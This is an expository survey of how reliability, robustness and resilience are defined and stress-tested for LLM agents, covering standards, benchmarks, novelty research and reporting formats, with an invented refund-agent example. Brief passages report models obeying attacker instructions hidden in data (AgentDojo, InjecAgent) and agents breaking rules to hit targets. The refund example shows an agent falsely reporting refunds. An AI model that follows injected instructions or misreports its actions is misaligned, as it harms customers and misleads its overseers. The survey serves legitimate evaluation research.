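Whoever repairs a fault needs to know where it is. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list each way a system can fail, along with its causes, warning signs and remedies. A changed tool interface shows up as a jump in tool errors and longer runs, and the remedies include health checks on the service and an adapter that translates between old and new versions. An agent's oversensitivity to a tool's schema shows up as a large drop in performance when testers change wording or inject faults. The remedies include checking replies against the schema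 and switching to a safe mode when they don't match.

Both entries describe the renamed field, but they lead to different work. If the shop's staff knew the order service had changed, they could translate "total" back to "amount" within minutes. If the incident log recorded only that the agent lacked a price, they would also have to search the customer's messages, the agent's memory and the payment records.

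Some incidents cannot be traced to one failed component. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician then follows. Their scheme has four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network or organisation around it. One incident may involve several levels. The renamed field would be a component failure, endless retries by the agent would be a failure of the loop, and an unauthorised refund would be a failure of conduct.

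This defence of the labels is convincing for repairs. It does not support the claim that agents handle one channel worse than another, because that comparison can change when a designer moves a perturbation from one channel to another.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers had carefully defined terms long before language-model agents existed. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr (2004) use "dependability" as the general term. Two of its attributes are reliability, which means "continuity of correct service", and safety, which means the absence of catastrophic consequences. They define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults.

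Rabanser and colleagues cite this work when they describe reliability as having several dimensions, including safety. What they call reliability is therefore closer to what Avizienis and colleagues call dependability.

The 2004 paper also distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the user no longer gets correct service. When the order service renames its field, the agent may record the price as missing, which is an error. If it then tells the customer that no refund is due, that is a failure. An agent that notices the price is missing and finds it under "total" has recovered from the error without failing.

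Whether the fault is external depends on where engineers draw the boundary of the system, and much of the disagreement about labels is about this boundary. If the system is the model and its scaffold, as in the Princeton study, the order service is part of the environment. Pan and colleagues also include data, tools, memory and human oversight in the system, so a broken schema is a failure of one of its components. Yet their questions about robustness cover schema changes, and they list schema faults among the environmental conditions that testers can deliberately make harsher.

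Official texts and surveys add further definitions. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) is the international standard for AI terminology. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) sets legal requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers test agents.

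| Source | Reliability | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avizienis and colleagues | Correct service continues | Dependability despite external faults | Not one of the main attributes |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Consistent intended behaviour and results | Performance holds under any circumstances | Quick recovery after an incident |
| NIST framework | Performance without failure for a set time under set conditions | Performance holds under a variety of circumstances | Withstanding unexpected events and changes, or degrading safely |
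| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not defined, but performance must be consistent over the system's life | Not defined, but linked to coping with errors and faults | Required against both faults and attacks |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Consistency and robustness together | Stable output when inputs or the environment change | Recovery from a changing environment, as part of robustness |
| Pan and colleagues | Dependable function for a stated period under stated conditions, with evidence | One of six dimensions to measure | Not separate, but recoverability is another of the six |

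The definitions of robustness differ in how much they demand. ISO/IEC 22989 calls for good performance under "any circumstances", which no test can show. A test can show that an agent performs well in a variety of circumstances if the tester specifies them. Article 15 sets no fixed level and asks for systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. This wording helps with the renamed field because nobody has to decide whether the order service belongs to the system or to its environment.

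Resilience means recovery in some of these texts and resistance in others. Suppose two agents each complete 82% of refunds before the field is renamed. One keeps notes between requests. After the change, it fails the first 10 requests, learns the new name and completes 82% of the next 90. The other never learns and completes about 74% of the 100 requests after the change, at a steady rate. Both average about 74%, so both have a Princeton robustness score of 0.90. Only the agent that learned is resilient by the ISO definition. A benchmark that reports one average for the whole test cannot distinguish them.

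Reliability has the widest range of meanings. In *Beyond pass@1* it means succeeding consistently over many uses, while Gupta's definition also includes robustness and fault tolerance. NIST and Pan et al. keep the older engineering requirement that reliability be defined over a stated period. If the refund agent handles 50 requests a day and each succeeds independently with probability 0.99, its reliability over one day is the chance that all 50 succeed, which is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Agent benchmarks rarely report such a figure because they do not measure how much work an agent does in a day.

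Pan and colleagues illustrate why this quantity, called exposure, matters with 479 California reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode. Ranking the four companies by total reports gives a different order from ranking them by reports per mile.

They also name the lack of an agreed definition of failure as a central challenge, and their own definition conflicts with the scoring of most benchmarks. They count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure. If a system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person, they count that as reliable behaviour. A program that checks only the final database would usually pass the first case and fail the second.

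### Forty safety benchmarks and none for robustness

The different meanings can hide a whole area of research. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks from 2023 to early 2026 into ten kinds of risk. Nine of the benchmarks mainly concern risks from several agents working together, and seven mainly concern memory. None focuses mainly on robustness and reliability, although seven partly cover it. The review concludes that robustness is "effectively unbenchmarked".

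The review's finding is consistent with the existence of the stress tests by Gupta, Zhou and others, because the review covered a different kind of benchmark. Li and colleagues used the words "safety", "security", "risk" and "alignment" to search for agent benchmarks, and excluded those that measure only task performance. Gupta's benchmark appeared in January 2026, within the search period, but it measures task success. Zhou and colleagues published theirs in May, after the search ended.

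The review also defines robustness as a safety problem. Its definition covers harmful actions based on invented facts, errors that grow over several steps, and safe behaviour that disappears when a request changes slightly. For example, an agent might refuse to refund a purchase to a stranger's card, then agree when the same person rewords the request. A test that counts only completed refunds would miss this. The finding is therefore reasonable about whether safe behaviour persists, but wrong about robustness in general.

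Li and colleagues also tested whether four safety benchmarks rank models similarly. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench measures whether they break rules to meet a performance target. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data they read. Eleven models had results on all four benchmarks.

To measure agreement, they used Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

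W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. If all the rankings are identical, W is 1. With four unrelated rankings, W averages 0.25, because some models rank well several times by chance. The published value is 0.10, with p = 0.94, so random rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time.

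On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models never obeyed the attacker, and Grok 4.20 did so in one of 50 cases. With scores this similar, the benchmark hardly ranks the models, so comparing it with another test of the same risk can't show whether the two agree.

The AgentDojo scores are also surprising. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every hidden instruction on AgentDojo but none on InjecAgent. Grok 4.20 scored best of the 11 models on AgentDojo and worst on each of the other three benchmarks. Li and colleagues explain that highly capable models follow all instructions, including the attacker's, and they note that the models rank similarly in most of AgentDojo's work settings. But reading the AgentDojo scale backwards by mistake would produce the same pattern, including the similar rankings.

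Recalculating W from the rounded published scores, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19. If the AgentDojo scale is reversed, W rises to about 0.56, which would be statistically significant. The direction of that scale should be checked before concluding that the rankings don't agree.

Even if the published figures are right, agreement may be low because refusing a harmful request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills, not because any benchmark is faulty. Li and colleagues also consider this interpretation. None of the four benchmarks tests incidental changes. The near-zero correlation between the two halves of *AgentPerturb* is more direct evidence about stress tests, though it covers only ten models.

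### How SAIL-ON tried to define novelty

The US defence research agency DARPA faced the same problem of definition in 2019, when it announced its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme. The programme aimed to develop systems that cope with situations their designers had not foreseen, and to find general principles for describing such situations. In the announcement's chess example, the board might grow during a game, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the goal might become capturing all the opponent's pawns. In decision-process terms, these change the state, the effects of actions and the reward, respectively.

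The programme defined novelty relative to the agent, as a situation that violates the explicit or implicit assumptions in the agent's model of the world. Researchers then sorted novelties into eight categories: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. They applied the scheme to domains as different as Monopoly, a version of Angry Birds, a Minecraft-based world and balancing a pole on a cart.

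Separate teams designed the novelties and kept them secret from the teams that built the agents. In a typical trial, an agent played ordinary games until the designers introduced a lasting change. The evaluators measured how soon the agent detected the change and how well it performed afterwards. In some trials they told the agent when the change had occurred, to distinguish a failure to notice it from a failure to adapt to it. ToolMaze draws a similar distinction by comparing announced and silent faults.

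A common list of categories did not remove the ambiguity. In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult and colleagues (2021), who came from several domains, reported running into inconsistent definitions and poorly specified problems. Their framework separately measures how much the world, the agent's observations and the agent's internal state differ from earlier experience, instead of giving each change one label. A change can be new in the world but invisible to the agent, like the refund missing from a stale order record. It can also look new but make no difference to the task, like the field called "total".

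This approach suits the four channels because one event can be described in terms of several of them at once. Its drawback is that researchers have to choose, for every domain, how to measure difference and how much difference makes something new. Two groups that choose differently will still disagree about whether the same change is new.

SAIL-ON's definition is even harder to apply to language-model agents. A team that built an agent to play Monopoly knew which rules the agent had learned. But a commercial language model has learned from documents about many services, and outsiders cannot list its assumptions about any of them. The model may even be more familiar with the changed version of an environment than with the original. GPT-3.5 did better in a web shop after Gu and colleagues replaced the original action names with synonyms.

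## Attempts to make stress tests a common standard

Two laboratories can run the same stress test without using the same terms for it, but they have to share the perturbation (for example, the same field renamed in the same way), the procedure (the scaffold, the number of runs and the scoring) and the form of the report. If they share only the perturbation, one laboratory might run each task once with automatic retries while the other runs it five times without them. If neither laboratory reports whether it used retries, readers can't tell why the scores differ.

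### Shared perturbations

Liu and colleagues call for public libraries of perturbations, along with fixed seeds, perturbation schedules and version-controlled tool schemas. For the refund agent, a library might include a program that renames "amount" to "total" in every order record. A fixed seed makes the program's random choices repeatable. The schedule sets when each change happens, such as a timeout on the third call. The schema version records the tools, parameters and fields that existed on the day of the test, so others can rebuild them after the payment provider changes its service.

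A fixed seed does not guarantee that agents face the same disruption, because they take different routes through a task. If the third tool call always fails, that call may be an order lookup for one agent and the refund itself for another. A schedule that names the tool, such as "the first call to the return tool times out", disrupts the two agents more equally.

Liu and colleagues also want joint protocols, which would combine perturbations as often as they occur together in real use. Suppose 20% of requests to a shop's agent contain typos and 10% meet a timeout. If the two are unrelated, 2% of requests have both. But during a big sale, customers type in a hurry while the servers are overloaded, so the true figure might be 5%. The shop would need its own records to find out. Such protocols must also cover many languages and tools at a reasonable cost, and Liu and colleagues consider them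 the most important open challenge for benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues have built part of this infrastructure for AgentRobustBench. They released the code and the perturbed tasks, and they run a public leaderboard that includes their 21 models. Contributors run a model on the tasks and upload its outputs, and a server scores them by the paper's fixed rules. This standardises the perturbations and the scoring, but contributors still control the run, so two of them could test the same model with different prompts and get different scores.

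A combined score also needs agreed weights. Zhou and colleagues average accuracy over all 3,522 perturbed cases, and 1,194 of these are tool errors. Tool errors therefore count for about a third of the score, whether or not they make up a third of the problems agents face in real use.

A common standard also needs a rule for calculating the margin of error. The five best models in the paper score between 50.2% and 52.9% on perturbed cases, with published margins of about 1.6 points either way. Those margins are calculated as if the 3,522 cases were independent, but the cases come from only 199 tasks. If all versions of a task succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 7 points. The true margin is between these two figures, so the order of the top five is less certain than the published margins suggest.

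### A shared procedure

The Princeton group runs every agent on its reliability dashboard itself, which gives it more control over the procedure than Zhou and colleagues have but limits the dashboard to 15 agents. OpenAI and Google, whose models the group tests, donated computing credits. The group's published changes to the scaffold show how much the procedure can affect a score. Besides the leaked answers, the group found that agents failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing, and that they had a function for reading files but none for writing them. A laboratory that used the same tasks with a working scaffold would have reported higher scores.

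The group recommends repeating tests at regular intervals, since an agent can get worse without announcement. It also wants organisations to set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, with higher minimums for agents that act alone than for assistants whose work a person checks. It does not propose specific scores.

MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 organisations that develops AI benchmarks, is trying to create a procedure companies can use for such decisions. In May 2025, MLCommons and four partners hosted a summit on agent reliability that 34 organisations attended. The starting question was which evaluations someone would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. A month later, MLCommons (2025) announced that it would work with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to develop an open standard for evaluating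 agent reliability. The standard is meant to cover correctness, safety, security and control. Robustness has no category of its own, so it is unclear where a timeout test would belong.

In December, MLCommons (2025) presented the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, a version 0.1 prototype released for comment. It rates a product on one task at a time, so a shop's agent could rate high for refunds and low for changing delivery addresses. To move up a level, the product must meet the reliability threshold for the next principle in a series, such as staying within its set boundaries. MLCommons acknowledges that a mature system would require immense effort and testing across thousands of tasks.

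Official standards are more general. MLCommons describes a division of labour in which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets objectives and benchmark organisations turn them into measurements. MLCommons also works on ISO's 42119 series on AI testing. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that a certificate under this standard does not certify anything about a particular agent. They find a similar gap in the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not measure a deployed agent's reliability.

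Hsu and colleagues write that in the United States, NIST's risk framework contains no metric, threshold or benchmark, and that its newer initiative on agent standards prioritises security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability. NIST has also drafted guidance on evaluation practices, AI 800-2. The Princeton group commented on the draft and asked NIST to cover reliability more broadly, because capability tests alone do not fully show how a system behaves.

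### Minimum rules for reports

A common report format is easier to adopt than a common test, because each group can keep its own tasks. The report has to describe the setup as well as the score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that prompt formats, inference settings and the execution context are part of what an evaluation measures, and that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or broken test software.

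Li and colleagues, who reviewed safety benchmarks for agents, found that 26 of the 45 entries in their comparison omitted basic information such as the number of tasks or tools. They propose that every new benchmark report at least eight things:

- the threats it considers and how much authority the agent has
- whether the environment is synthetic, emulated, in a container or live
- a metric that combines safety and usefulness
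- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm, weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the designers checked any language model used as a judge
- how closely scores follow the models' general capability

Several items on the list would improve stress tests. For example, the refusal rate would expose an agent that never pays a refund twice but is of little use because it hands every refund to a person when the return tool times out. The last item requires results from many models, so it is reasonable to ask of a benchmark's designers but not of a shop reporting on one agent. The list also omits things a robustness gap depends on, including the clean score, the strength and frequency of the perturbation, and the scaffold's retry rules.

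For robustness tests, Li and colleagues recommend at least five paraphrases of each test case, and tasks with at least five tool calls to show whether errors build up. They also want the field to agree on an "anchor suite" of eight to ten benchmarks that everybody runs. A shared suite would make comparisons easier, but if models rank differently on different benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks would influence which model comes first. Publishing the score for each benchmark separately would reduce that problem.

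### The Agent Reliability Profile

In a September 2026 working draft circulated for comment, Hsu and colleagues propose a more detailed report for banks and other financial firms. Hsu, now at MLCommons, is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The proposal responds partly to April 2026 guidance in which US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI outside their rules for managing model risk.

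An Agent Reliability Profile describes one deployed agent, including its model, scaffold, tools and access rights. It states the conditions under which the firm claims that the agent is reliable, written as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where D is the deployment, T its level of autonomy, O the setting it is meant for, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and C the controls around it. The two sets of actions count as one axis, which makes four. The framework could be adapted to other industries, so the table applies it to the refund agent, with invented entries.

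| Axis | What the Profile records | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One of five tiers, from T0 (takes no action) to T4 (acts without approval inside fixed limits) | T4 for refunds up to $100 |
| Setting | The use, data, customers, place and cost of failure | US customers returning items bought through the shop's own checkout |
| Actions | Permitted and prohibited classes, out of 12 | May read orders, write to customers and move money; may not change access rights or create other agents |
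| Controls | Safeguards in the model, tools, scaffold and environment | A $100 limit built into the return tool; a log of every call |

Each entry can fail a test. At tier T2, for example, a person must approve every material action. If the log shows that staff approve everything within seconds, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, whatever the firm's policy. They also suggest occasionally planting a wrong but harmless proposal, blocked before it takes effect, to see whether reviewers catch it.

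The Profile also sets floors, which are minimum conditions the agent has to meet. If the agent fails one, the firm can't issue the Profile, however high its average score. A floor for the refund agent might be that it never attempts to pay the same refund twice.

The evidence comes in three levels. At Level 1 the firm compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. Each axis gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has tested the refund agent's permitted actions but the shop has only described its controls, the Profile is Level 1. Agents that an independent assessor has tested in a shared environment with hidden, rotating scenarios get a separate label, and only their results support comparisons between firms.

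A Profile expires after a set period, which is one month in both published examples. Some changes end it sooner, including a new setting, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, or a new model or scaffold that could alter the tested behaviour. If the shop updates the model, it knows that the Profile may no longer apply. But if the payment provider renames a field without notice, the Profile remains formally valid until the shop's monitoring detects the change. Hsu and colleagues accept that some risk remains between checks.

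The Profile standardises how results are reported much more than how agents are tested. Its scenarios include tool and network failures, unclear instructions and outdated data. For repeated runs, it adopts measures from Rabanser and colleagues but rejects a combined score. It doesn't specify how often tools should fail, and it lists the number of repeats as an open question. Two banks could therefore both report that their agents passed a tool-failure test, even if one made 2% of calls fail and the other 40%.

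### A complete result

The following invented entry for the refund agent combines the reporting rules with the details that a stress test needs.

| Part of the result | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact versions of the model, prompts and scaffold; automatic retries off |
| Tasks | 200 refunds, task set 3, tool schemas of 1 October 2026 |
| Perturbation | The first call to the return tool times out; in half of the runs, the refund has already gone through |
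| Runs | 5 clean and 5 perturbed per task, with listed seeds |
| Accuracy | 82% clean, 70% perturbed; gap of 12 points, 95% interval 8 to 16 |
| All five runs correct | 61% of tasks clean, 45% perturbed |
| Failures in 1,000 perturbed runs | 180 passed to staff, 90 false reports of a refund, 30 double refunds |
| Floor | No double refunds: failed |
| Match with live use | 10% of requests met a timeout in September; the share already paid is unknown |
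| Expires | 31 October, or on any change to the model, scaffold or return tool |

A leaderboard might print only the 70% or the 12-point gap, and the shop couldn't learn from either number that the agent paid 30 customers twice. The retry setting also matters, because software that automatically repeated every timed-out call could have paid twice in up to half of the runs, and readers might have blamed the model.

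### Is it too early?

One argument against adopting a standard now is that developers will train for it. AgentRobustBench's tasks are public, and training on similar perturbations already raises scores, but it may not prepare a model for other faults.

The usual response is to keep the same generator but change the tasks it produces. A generator is a program that takes a task and a seed and produces a perturbed version of the task, for example by renaming a field. Everyone can inspect the generator's rules, but the organisers draw new seeds for each round and keep the resulting tasks secret until the round ends. The Princeton group recommends a similar design, in which software renames fields, reorders responses and injects faults. This prevents developers from memorising particular tasks, but they can still practise on the kinds of change the generator makes, so the organisers would also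 have to add new kinds from time to time.

New instances may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the organisers need to rerun some old agents in each round, as with tests on the live web. This is difficult if a company has withdrawn its model.

Training for a test can also help if the test resembles real use. MLCommons compares AI benchmarks to crash tests for new cars. It reports that the share of cars with five-star ratings in one large market rose from almost nothing to more than 86% over several decades. Manufacturers presumably designed cars to do well in the test, and buyers benefited to the extent that the test crashes resembled real ones. Nobody has yet shown that agents with better stress-test scores fail less often in real use.

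Another objection is that different kinds of work involve different changes in the environment. A telephone agent has to cope with noise on the line, while an outdated account record may be a greater risk for a bank's agent. A single test for both would waste effort on changes that one of them never meets. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses of agents in finance alone. They conclude that only the format for describing a setting can be standardised, and that experts must write each setting individually.

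This is a good argument against a universal set of perturbations, but a weaker one against a common core of tests. Timeouts, renamed fields and repeated runs matter to almost every agent that calls tools. A standard could require tests of these and let each industry add its own. The bank and the telephone company could then compare their agents, but only on the core tests.

The third concern is that an early mistake may become permanent. The Princeton group, for example, had to correct its first formula for outcome consistency. If companies had already written a minimum consistency score into their contracts, the correction would have changed which agents met it, and the companies affected would have argued about which version of the formula applied.

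Version numbers and raw data make such mistakes easier to repair. If a report includes the result of every run, anyone can recalculate the score with a new formula without retesting the agent. Hsu and colleagues also include stopping points in their five-phase plan. In the first phase, different institutions describe the same agents to see whether they use the same words. The shared benchmark comes last and is probably the most expensive part.

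Waiting to adopt a common standard has risks too. Companies that sell tools for governing agents already use their own formats, which become harder to replace as more customers depend on them. Hsu and colleagues also warn that if a serious incident happens before a common framework exists, regulators may respond with crude rules that block useful agents.

These arguments don't apply equally to report formats, perturbations and pass marks. Adopting a common report format now carries little risk, because people can record the retry setting or the number of runs without committing to a theory of robustness. Shared perturbation generators are also worth trying if their makers number each version. Fixed pass marks are harder to defend because, according to Hsu and colleagues, it is still an open question which measures best predict real incidents.
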